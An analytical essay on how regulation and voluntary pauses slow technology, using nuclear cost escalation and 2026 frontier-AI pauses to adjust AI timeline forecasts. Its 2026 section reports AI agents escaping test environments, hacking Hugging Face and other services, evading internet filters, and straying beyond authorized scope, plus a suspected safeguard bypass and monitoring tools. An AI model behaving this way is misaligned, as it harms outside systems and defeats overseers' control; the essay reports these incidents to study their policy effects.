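Critics of system dynamics have long objected that it assigns exact numbers to poorly understood things, which makes guesses look like established facts. Public grievance, for example, has no natural unit, so a graph showing it rise from 0.3 to 0.5 may look like a measurement even though the modeler made up the scale.

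Petillo and colleagues call this the reification trap and reply that the objection misunderstands the model's purpose. They argue that it would be a fair criticism of a model meant to formalise settled knowledge, but theirs maps a small part of a subject too large to specify fully. They also say that building the model made them less certain. Assumptions they had never examined became "visible and uncomfortable" once they had to be precise enough to calculate with, and they became aware of more things they didn't know.

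The reply is convincing about the people who build the model. They have to decide whether grievance responds to incidents in the past month or the past decade, which a written account can easily leave vague. The reply is less convincing about people who see only the finished graph, because they haven't had the experience that made the builders cautious. The team hopes the model will become an educational resource, with adjustable settings for activists and policymakers, but a user who moves a slider and sees AI stop may well be more confident in the result than the team is.

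The model's output is also harder to use as evidence because the team checks it against their own sense of what is plausible. If a run gives an implausible outcome, they reconsider the logic that produced it. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in reasoning, but it means the final graphs partly reflect what the team already expected. If they had thought regulation would obviously fail, they might have kept revising a model in which it succeeded. The team seems aware of this. They call the results of modelling such a large and uncertain subject "somewhat arbitrary", treat the output mainly as a consistency check, and find modelling most valuable for making causes explicit.

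The team had not done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings across reasonable ranges and measure how much the results change. They attribute this to limits of time and software, and call the analysis the natural next step. They also say that results that depend on precise settings would be a sign of a modelling error.

A sensitivity analysis of the small model shows why that last rule needs care. Suppose the acceleration rate is 0.5 and a forecaster knows only that the conversion rate is between 0.25 and 0.75 a year, with every value equally likely. Full AGI then has a 20% chance of arriving by year 8.7, a 50% chance of arriving by year 18 and a 39% chance of never arriving. Without regulation it would arrive in year 4.6. The equations can be right and still give results this varied, because a small difference in speed can decide the outcome when one self-reinforcing process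 races another. A forecaster who doesn't know the speeds should therefore report a wide range.

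## Nuclear power as a case where regulation tightened with deployment

The rates in the AI Safety Camp team's model are guesses, but for American nuclear power, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff estimated how much more each new plant cost as the industry grew. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), he attributed much of the increase to stricter safety rules. If he was right, his equation describes a regulatory brake that tightens with deployment, at a rate estimated from data.

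### Komanoff's equation

Komanoff collected the construction costs that utilities had reported to the federal government for 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978, with a combined capacity of 39,265 megawatts. He took out inflation in construction prices and the interest that utilities paid while building. Phung (1987), in *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics*, a review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the resulting equation, which in slightly condensed form is

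$$\text{cost per kilowatt} = K \times M^{-0.2} \times E^{-0.105} \times N^{0.577}.$$

*M* is the reactor's size in megawatts, *E* is the number of reactors its design firm had worked on, and *N* is the country's total nuclear capacity. *K* combines the fixed multipliers, such as 1.28 for a plant in the Northeast and 1.20 for one with cooling towers.

Doubling the size of a reactor lowers its cost per kilowatt by 13%, and doubling the design firm's experience lowers it by 7%. Doubling the national fleet raises the cost per kilowatt by 49%, because cost scales with fleet size to the power 0.577, and $2^{0.577}$ is 1.49.

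Phung's report gives the equation without a standard error or measure of fit, and 46 plants is a small sample for seven explanatory variables. Komanoff's later forecast offers a rough check. According to *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff 1985), a reactor cost 1.05 times as much to build as a coal plant in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978. Komanoff had predicted a ratio between 1.75 and 2.65 for plants finished in the mid to late 1980s, and the actual average was running between 2.0 and 2.5. But the predicted range was wide, and he made the forecast after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, so its success doesn't show that fleet size alone drove the costs.

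He also fitted an equation to 116 coal plants, and its fleet exponent, 0.615, is slightly higher than the nuclear one. But the coal fleet already had 260,400 megawatts in 1971, and the sampled plants enlarged it by only about 27%. By that equation, this growth adds 16% to the cost of a plant. The nuclear fleet started far smaller, so similar additions multiplied its size several times.

### Why a bigger fleet would make each plant dearer

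According to Touran (2020), Komanoff reasoned that harm to outsiders and the public's proximity to plants both increase as the fleet grows, which makes fleet size the strongest driver of cost for any kind of power plant. A regulator who wants to keep the total danger from growing has to make each plant safer as more are built. If *N* plants of equal size each have a yearly accident risk *r*, the total risk is *Nr*, so *r* must halve when *N* doubles.

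On this reading, the exponent mixes two quantities. Suppose regulators reduce *r* in proportion to $N^{-\theta}$, and the cost of a plant rises in proportion to $r^{-\eta}$. Then

$$\text{cost} \propto N^{\theta\eta}, \qquad \theta\eta = 0.577.$$

If regulators hold total risk constant (θ = 1), halving a plant's risk adds 49% to its cost. If they offset only half of the growth (θ = 0.5), halving the risk adds 123%. The cost data are consistent with either strict regulators and cheap safety measures or lenient regulators and expensive ones. The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting reactor costs, but it does for applying these estimates to another technology.

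Phung objected that there is no engineering reason for a plant to cost more as the industry builds more of them, unless society turns against a technology once it grows past some critical size. He meant this as a criticism, but the exception he allows is a fair description of a deployment trigger. He also pointed out that Komanoff left out the cost of refitting older plants. If regulators required those refits too, the growth of the fleet cost the industry more than the equation shows.

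Federal rules on nuclear power multiplied while the number of reactors was growing. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites Komanoff's count of the federal guides on acceptable design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new campaign groups and ambitious politicians in the 1970s broke up a long alliance between the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress. More reactors presumably gave more people a reason to join those groups, but the groups might have grown anyway.

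### What Three Mile Island added

The rival explanation is that regulators responded to accidents. Pielke reports a comparison by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus between reactors finished before Three Mile Island and those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. Because these are overnight costs, which exclude interest, Pielke attributes the cost difference to redesign and physical rework.

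The accident explains only part of the 2.8-fold difference in cost, because the later reactors also joined a larger fleet. If the fleet had doubled between the typical early reactor and the typical late one, its growth would account for a factor of 1.49 under Komanoff's equation, leaving 1.88 for the accident and everything else. If the fleet had quadrupled, only 1.26 would be left. The accident could therefore have nearly doubled costs or raised them by about a quarter, depending on how much the fleet grew.

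Reactor costs were rising well before 1979. Komanoff's 1985 article lists two other independent studies that found this, one by a team at Harvard and MIT and one at the Rand Corporation. Costs rose 15% to 20% between March 1967 and March 1968, according to an Atomic Energy Commission report cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*. However, some of the causes, such as more expensive labor and materials, affected every kind of power plant.

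The market for reactors was also in trouble before the accident. Komanoff, in *Nuclear Power* (2026), a page on his own work, dates the collapse of the American industry to roughly 1973 to 1981. His 1985 figures suggest one reason. Because uranium fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost 20% to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same lifetime cost. By 1978, after years of gradual cost increases, the average reactor cost 50% more to build, so a utility would do better to order a coal plant.

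Utilities may not have noticed at the time. Komanoff complained in 1985 that the Department of Energy's 1977 estimate for reactors due in 1986 was about half what such plants turned out to cost.

### Causes other than safety rules

Factors unrelated to safety caused some of the slowdown. Touran describes electricity use growing by 7% a year in the 1960s, when utilities ordered more than 100 reactors. In the 1970s demand growth slowed sharply and interest rates rose. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a 1989 study that attributed the end of new orders to weak demand, rising costs, bad management and public opposition. A model that attributed every cancelled order to regulation would overstate how much regulation slowed deployment.

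Analysts disagree about how much delay itself added to costs. Phung puts the share of final cost that depends on time, mostly interest and inflation, at about 15% before the 1970s and as much as 60% later. Komanoff replies that most of this time-related cost disappears after adjusting for the time value of money. At 10% interest, customers are no better off with a $3.0 billion reactor today than with a $3.3 billion reactor a year from now. He also cites River Bend, which took less time than average to build but had the fourth-highest real cost per kilowatt in the industry.

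In *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs*, Phung had complained more broadly that critics of nuclear power ignored rising costs throughout the economy. That objection is weak against this equation, which uses costs adjusted for construction inflation.

Poor management is a more serious rival to regulation as an explanation for rising reactor costs. Komanoff calculates that real costs rose 14% a year from the early 1970s, about sixfold in all. He blames new and more strictly applied safety requirements, and managers who failed to adapt to them. These causes compound each other, because a rule change during construction does more damage to a badly run project. Komanoff, who once campaigned against nuclear power and now supports it, gives management even more weight in a September 2026 paper with James Boucher. They expect new American reactors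 to cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, about half what Georgia Power spent on the recent Vogtle 3 and 4, and blame the company for the difference.

Analysts also disagree about whether standard designs would have helped. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that people exaggerate the lack of standardization and that regulation explains more. Komanoff's study of France found that building identical reactors in large numbers saved money, though real costs still rose 3% to 4% a year over 58 reactors.

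### Fleet size in, cost and delay out

Komanoff's equation becomes a trigger function once everything except the fleet stays fixed. Its output is the brake's strength. If $N_0$ is the starting fleet, the cost multiplier is

$$m(N) = \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{0.577}.$$

The equation contains no construction times, so estimating the delay takes a second step. In the Three Mile Island comparison, cost differs by a factor of 2.8 and construction time by a factor of 2.2, which is about $2.8^{0.77}$. If construction time always scales with cost in this way, its exponent is 0.577 × 0.77, or about 0.44. This estimate is crude because it relies on one comparison, and River Bend shows that cost and time don't always change together. The table applies this exponent to a reactor that would take six years to build at the starting fleet size.

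| Fleet relative to the start | Extra cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 26% | 7.2 years |
| 2 times | 49% | 8.1 years |
| 4 times | 123% | 11.0 years |
| 8 times | 232% | 15.0 years |

If the fleet doubles, the next reactor costs about 50% more and takes two years longer to build. The percentage increase in cost is the same whether the fleet grows from 10,000 to 20,000 megawatts or from 50,000 to 100,000. The function has no threshold and never stops construction completely.

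Extending the curve far beyond the data would also be unwise. Lewis Perl, a consultant to the utilities, saw the same steep rise in the 1970s but read it as the temporary growth phase of a cycle, and forecast that future reactors would cost only 1.44 times as much as coal plants. The actual ratio was 2.0 to 2.5. Komanoff accuses him of hiding the trend by mixing the costs of finished plants with utilities' own optimistic estimates for unfinished ones. But Perl's general point is still valid, because a short stretch of rising data can fit a curve that flattens later as well as one that keeps rising.

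### Why fleet, date and accidents are hard to separate

An analyst who wants to compare the explanations might fit

$$\ln C = a + \beta \ln N + \gamma t + \delta n,$$

where *C* is the cost of a plant, *t* is the date and *n* is the number of accidents so far. The trouble comes if the fleet grows at a steady rate *g*. Then ln *N* equals ln $N_0$ + *gt*, and the data reveal only the sum $\beta g + \gamma$, however many plants the analyst collects.

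Komanoff's cost increase of 14% a year is 0.131 in natural logs, which is the combined contribution of fleet growth and the date. A fleet effect of 0.577 explains the whole increase if the fleet grows by about 25% a year. A date effect of 0.131 with no fleet effect produces the same costs. Once the fleet stops growing, costs level off under the fleet model but nearly double in the next five years under the date model. Soldatos raised a related objection, that the regressions by Komanoff and others ignored how much technology and regulation changed from year to year.

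If every reactor has the same small chance of an accident each year, the expected number of accidents also grows with the total years that reactors have run. Once a fleet has grown at a steady rate for long enough, this total grows at the same rate as the fleet. The Three Mile Island accident can't have produced Komanoff's coefficient, because his sample stops in 1978, but a run of smaller mishaps could have.

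One way to separate the causes of rising costs is to compare countries, where the causes can vary independently. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in many of them than in the United States, and fell in some. A growing fleet therefore doesn't raise costs by itself. It seems to do so only where the political system reacts to growth as the American one did, or where the industry copes as badly as the American one.

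Comparisons within one country are another source of evidence, since plants built at the same time share the same national fleet size. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that environmentalist attitudes and policies were associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. The study presents this as suggestive evidence that local opposition matters, and recommends larger samples and direct measures of opposition. The finding supports a political cause for higher costs but does not show that fleet size caused those attitudes and policies.

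Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster comes closest to isolating the effect of an accident from that of deployment. Komanoff recounts that Germany sped up its reactor closures, although the meltdowns happened in Japan and did not change the size of the German fleet. Accidents can matter less where economics already discourages new plants. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, judged that a nuclear revival was unlikely even before Fukushima, partly because plants cost so much to build.

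### How far the case carries to AI

Komanoff's method applies to AI better than his numerical estimate does. A comparable estimate for AI would need the cost and duration of dozens of similar projects, along with a consistent measure of deployment. Komanoff had such records because utilities filed their costs with the government. Reactors also changed slowly enough for him to include a 1971 reactor and a 1978 reactor in the same equation. It would be a generous assumption that two AI models seven years apart are similar enough for this.

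The exponent is probably too high for some AI rules. Every new reactor has to be built to the safety standard, so the industry pays for compliance each time. An AI company can test and correct a model once and then run millions of copies. If the rule applies to the model, wider deployment spreads the cost over more users. A rule that required human supervision of each use would be more like the nuclear case.

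Tighter nuclear regulation slowed the construction of later reactors, which used a technology that already existed. AI timeline forecasts usually estimate when the first system will pass some milestone. Rules prompted by AI deployment would delay that date only if they also covered research or reduced the revenue that pays for it.

Suppose that they do, and that they slow AI research according to the nuclear exponent for delay, 0.44. This case is hypothetical because nobody has estimated the exponent for AI. The table uses the earlier climbs of 2, 5 and 10 years. Deployment either rises fourfold in step with capability or doubles every five years regardless of capability.

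| Climb without a brake | Deployment rises fourfold by the milestone | Deployment doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 years | 13.8 years | 15.4 years |

A regulatory burden that grows with deployment delays every path, so the median arrival date moves later, but no path stops. When deployment follows a schedule independent of capability progress, slow paths are delayed most because AI has more years to spread before they reach the milestone. This stretches the late tail, as a per-month trigger does.

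Gradually rising costs helped end new orders for nuclear reactors because utilities could buy coal plants instead and sell the same electricity. A company racing to build the most capable AI has no such substitute. It might settle for a cheaper, weaker model if its customers would accept one, but if it wants to reach the capability milestone itself, rising costs would slow it but not stop it until it ran out of money.

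## Brakes applied to frontier AI in 2026, and what set them off

Frontier AI has had only a handful of brakes, compared with the 46 reactors Komanoff used for his nuclear equation. Nearly all the brakes date from the second half of 2026. AI companies imposed most of them on themselves, and the ones that have ended lasted weeks. The table lists the main ones up to the end of November 2026.

| Start | Who braked | Trigger | What stopped | Length and release |
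|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Suspected way around a model's safeguards | All access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days, until the department lifted its order |
| July | OpenAI | Incident: its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Research runs that could reach the internet, then some training | Two weeks for most training, until 28 August for the largest run |
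| Summer | Anthropic | Incidents: Claude models acted without permission on outside systems during tests | Some cyber tests and riskier training | Several weeks, and most work had resumed by 1 September |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Capability: possible "Critical" hacking ability | Work on the Astra model that fell short of new security rules | Rollout began on 3 September, 27 days later |
| September | OpenAI | Incident: an agent got past internet controls during training | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced |
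| Late September | OpenAI | Test results: the model strayed beyond its permitted tasks | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when announced |
| November | Anthropic | A higher safety standard, with no incident | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

### An order that took effect the same evening

Only one of these brakes began with a government. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department didn't order a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check who was covered, according to The Hacker News'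 *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

The letter gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government believed it had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says those safeguards limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case for the order. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed publicly (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

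The order partly answers whether the US government could slow AI companies without a new law. Greenberg Traurig considers it the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind, and it took hours. A timeline model that assumes an eight-month lag for every government brake would have missed it. But the order restricted who could use two finished models and didn't limit the computing power Anthropic could use for the next one. It would delay a milestone that requires a commercially available system, but it would have only a small effect on the date of an Automated Coder, mostly because foreign employees lost access.

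The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about restrictions on a system's *initial* public release, so the Commerce Department's order, which came a few days after release, probably doesn't count. The experts gave a 25% chance of such a restriction by 2028. A modeller who used that figure as the chance of any government brake would have been surprised within weeks of the survey.

### A capability threshold that fired on doubt

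OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It had concluded this the night before from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

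This is the clearest real example of a fixed capability threshold, with one difference from the simple form. The company acted when it could no longer exclude a crossing, before it had established one. If $c^*$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a crossing that the company will tolerate, the brake begins at

$$t_B = \min\{t : P(c(t) \ge c^*) > \varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 on the capability index, the tests have a standard error of 0.05, and the company brakes once the chance of a crossing exceeds 5%. It then brakes when its estimate reaches about 0.72. On the steady five-year climb, that is about five months before the estimate would reach 0.8. Less precise tests make this kind of brake start earlier, whereas late estimates from assessors delayed braking.

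Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it still planned to release the model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it justified this decision by pointing to safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

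Capability therefore triggers the brake, and evidence of safety ends it, as in Plan A. In a regime-switching model where the brake ends only when capability falls back below the threshold, Astra would have stayed on hold forever.

### Pauses after incidents

The Hugging Face attack had already slowed OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, then cleared each kind of work separately.

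A longer pause followed in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and still had some smaller experimental runs on hold on 1 September. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had also paused 25% of production engineering projects while engineers worked on security.

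OpenAI attributes the August slowdown to both the attack and the Astra results, although Astra had no part in the attack. Nobody outside the company can say how many days of delay came from each. A modeller who enters them as two two-week brakes may be counting some days twice.

The monitoring that OpenAI added could slow research more than its two-week pause, which happened only once. Monitoring an activity takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If a company with a fixed amount of research compute had to monitor all of it, about 83% would remain for research. By Gan's square-root rule, research would then run about 9% slower, losing about a month of progress every year. Nine percent is an upper limit, since OpenAI monitors only part of its work.

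OpenAI's monitoring system also includes a much smaller brake. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's description, staff carry out this pause, though Fortune (2026) calls it automatic. Anthropic has built a tool that automatically ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. Such brakes could be triggered hundreds of times a year without anyone outside noticing, so a count of announced pauses is a poor measure of how often they are used.

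Anthropic's incidents involved models it had deliberately tested without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment allowed internet access. Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 1 September it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some activity but neither was stopping.

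OpenAI braked again in September, this time pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reports differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent got past internet filtering during a training run and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

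Days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and Reuters repeated, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Its predecessor had been released partly because it did well at staying within scope. A timeline model that assumes safety evidence only accumulates would miss this kind of setback, because a new AI model can fail a test that the last one passed.

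### A pledge withdrawn, and a pause without one

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and rolled back its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The trigger function for a pause therefore now depends on the gap between companies as well as on capability.

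Anthropic paused twice in the nine months after March, although a forecaster reading the policy that month would reasonably have lowered the chance of a pause. In November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced the second pause, a delay in pretraining the company's next model. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage of Amodei's essay. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

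In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. His argument makes the November delay look like a capability brake. The delay is hard to include in a model, though, because no threshold was published, and outsiders could not have predicted it from test scores. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

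A six-week pause at the Automated Coder stage would delay the end of the takeoff by about two weeks, according to Gan's formula for compute that builds up during a pause. That figure is only a guide to the size of the effect, because AI hasn't reached that stage and Anthropic will presumably use some of the idle compute for other research.

How much a pause delays a milestone also depends on competitors. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader pauses for *d* months and the next company is *g* months behind, the first arrival at the milestone is delayed by the smaller of *d* and *g*. A pause by any other company doesn't change the first arrival date. Most of the 2026 pauses were shorter than these gaps, so they could delay the first arrival by their full length or not at all,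 depending on whether the pausing company was ahead.

Anthropic now also makes each new frontier model wait 14 days before it helps create its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The nine-month rule has the same structure, so the same toy equation gives a rough estimate of its strength.

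| Wait before AI can help build its successor | 12-month doubling time becomes | 3-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 90 days | 13.9 months | 4.7 months |
| 9 months | about 17 months | about 7 months |

Anthropic's current rule would barely slow research at today's pace. UNN attributes the rule's shortness to competition and to investors, who could buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market from November.

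### Thresholds written into law

Several laws have triggers too, most of them based on computing power. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the main ones. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required a training cost above $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it can't explain any slowdown in 2026.

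A compute threshold is the fixed threshold $c^*$ with training compute as a rough proxy for capability, and the proxy is getting worse. Better hardware keeps lowering the cost of a given number of calculations. In 2023, $10^{26}$ calculations cost roughly $100 million, and at the 25% yearly hardware growth in Davidson's model, the same run would cost about half as much three years later. Reasoning models have also weakened the link between training compute and capability. Some recent proposals therefore base the threshold on a company's spending on AI research or compute instead of on any single model.

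None of these laws seems to slow development much. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. The EU rules add duties such as evaluating models and reporting serious incidents, but a company can do that work while it trains the next model. Paperwork can become a brake when a project can't start until the paperwork is done. US environmental impact statements took an average of 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, according to a 2014 government report that the paper cites. The AI laws don't make training wait for approval in that way.

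The paper proposes a different kind of threshold, the automatability trigger. Lawmakers would pass a rule now and have it take effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. If $\kappa(c)$ is the cost of compliance when capability is *c*, the rule begins once

$$\kappa(c) \le \kappa^*,$$

where $\kappa^*$ is a cost that lawmakers set in advance. AI might test other models for flaws, write the transparency reports and answer the regulator's questions. Companies would then avoid the burden of a premature law, and start-ups would suffer less than they do from rules that only a large firm can afford.

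The paper's trigger depends on capability and is designed to make the resulting brake as weak as possible. Suppose compliance would take 10% of a company's research compute today and 1% once AI does the work. By the square-root rule, a five-year climb would take about three months longer at 10% and about nine days longer at 1%. Nine days is an overestimate, since the compliance requirement would apply for only part of the climb. A forecaster should therefore give an automatability trigger a high chance of firing, if such a law passes, and almost no effect on the arrival date.

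The exception is a rule that requires a fixed wait, which AI can't shorten. The paper gives the example of a six-month "adaptation buffer" before a developer may distribute the weights of its most advanced models. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is the same kind of rule.

Stronger capability triggers exist only as proposals. Amodei wants a qualified agency to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he does not specify the thresholds in his essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, OpenAI calls for companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

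OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the company calls it its closest approximation of a model's IQ. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, which would give forecasters something close to a public capability index. But a model can gain a lot of skill from reinforcement learning, and its perplexity may not improve by a similar amount.

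The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also supports thresholds, but its version might hardly slow AI. Once automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. The institute says AI could still improve much faster than today under this policy. It also fears that, without preparation, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on new data centres.

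### How often brakes fired and how long they lasted

The table lists seven brakes in the first 11 months of 2026, or about 7.6 a year. Even if they were independent, seven events would be consistent with any rate between about 3 and 16 a year. They weren't independent, because OpenAI's July and August measures overlapped, and its September pause and the shelved release came within days of each other. Counting each pair as one brake leaves five. Adding Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos from general release to the original seven makes eight.

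These figures also describe two companies and one government, all under unusually close public scrutiny. They would not include a company that slowed a training run without telling anyone.

The pauses with a known end lasted from two weeks to about a month, and Anthropic's current one will last at least six weeks. The known durations are biased toward short pauses, because those were the most likely to have ended by late autumn. Two of OpenAI's pauses began without an end date. A fitted model should count an unfinished pause as lasting at least as long as it has so far, instead of leaving it out.

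Three brakes followed incidents, one followed a suspected flaw in safeguards, one a capability assessment, one a failed behaviour test, and one a change in a company's standards. These categories overlap. The agents could attack Hugging Face only because they were good at hacking, and a way around Fable 5's safeguards alarmed officials only because of what the model could do. Capability, use and incidents all increased over 2026, so their effects are hard to separate from each other and from the passage of time, as in nuclear power.

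The data are also consistent with both a per-month trigger and a trigger per step in capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 7.6 brakes a year is the same as 0.54 brakes per index point. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a per-month trigger would still predict 7.6 brakes a year, while a per-step trigger would predict about 15. The June order, the Astra pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 are slight evidence for a per-step trigger, because each was a decision about a particular new model.

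### Whether the capability index shows a dent

Epoch's best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly above the trend, so the brakes had no visible effect on the rate of improvement.

This is weak evidence that the brakes did nothing. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress would amount to about half a point, and the 27 days between the Astra alarm and its rollout to about one point. Epoch's score for the same model differs by 0.4 points between editions of its tables. A single unusually good release would hide the whole effect.

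It is also too early to test whether the brakes slowed progress on the index. The index scores models that outsiders can evaluate. Astra was mostly finished by August, and the summer pauses mainly held back future versions. The September and November brakes came after the last score. Any slowdown should appear in the scores of models released in 2027.

Still, the record rules out the strongest reading of the table, that each brake stopped all frontier progress. If the four brakes that had begun by Astra's rollout had each done so for three weeks, one after another, the best score would have been about three points lower. Reaching 167 despite those pauses would have required underlying progress of around 19 points a year, well above anything Epoch has measured.

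The underlying pace could still be faster, however. UNN reports that a November METR study found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The Institute for Progress points out that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a new, steeper trend since Mythos, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August. If AI help sped up progress at the same time as brakes slowed it, the two effects could have offset each other and kept the line on Epoch's chart straight.

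### Counting the same pause twice

That possibility causes a problem for anyone who extrapolates recent progress and then adds a policy brake. If brakes removed a share $\varphi$ of progress during the period used to fit the trend, the fitted speed is already too low:

$$v_{\text{fitted}} = (1 - \varphi)\,v, \qquad v_{\text{double}} = (1 - \varphi)^2\,v.$$

Here *v* is the speed without brakes, and $v_{\text{double}}$ is what the modeller gets by applying the same brakes again to the fitted speed.

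As an invented example, suppose a model fits a trend of 14 points a year to a period when brakes removed two months of progress from every twelve. Without brakes, the trend would have been 16.8 points a year. A milestone 56 points away would take 3.3 years without brakes and 4 years if brakes continued at the same rate. A modeller who starts from 14 and subtracts another two months a year would count the brakes twice and get 4.8 years.

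The cleanest correction is to first estimate how fast capability would have grown without the brakes. A modeller can move each delayed model's release date earlier by the length of its pause, refit the trend, and then use the trigger function to add brakes in the simulated future. Moving Astra's rollout earlier by the full 27 days raises growth since GPT-5 from about 16 to about 17 points a year. This overcorrects, because OpenAI kept working on parts of the model throughout the pause. The same shift raises Epoch's two-year trend less, from 14 to about 14.5 points a year.

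Shifting dates doesn't remove the effect of permanent requirements such as monitoring, which slow progress in every later month. It also requires knowing which models a pause delayed, and companies seldom publish that.

A forecaster who expects brakes to keep arriving at the 2026 rate can reasonably leave the trend uncorrected. This fails if brakes depend on capability, because the fitted trend includes only the brakes that the AI of 2026 provoked, and stronger AI would provoke more. A forecast that assumes no slowdown, like the AI Futures Project's, needs the corrected speed in either case, because a trend that includes pauses is slower than uninterrupted progress.
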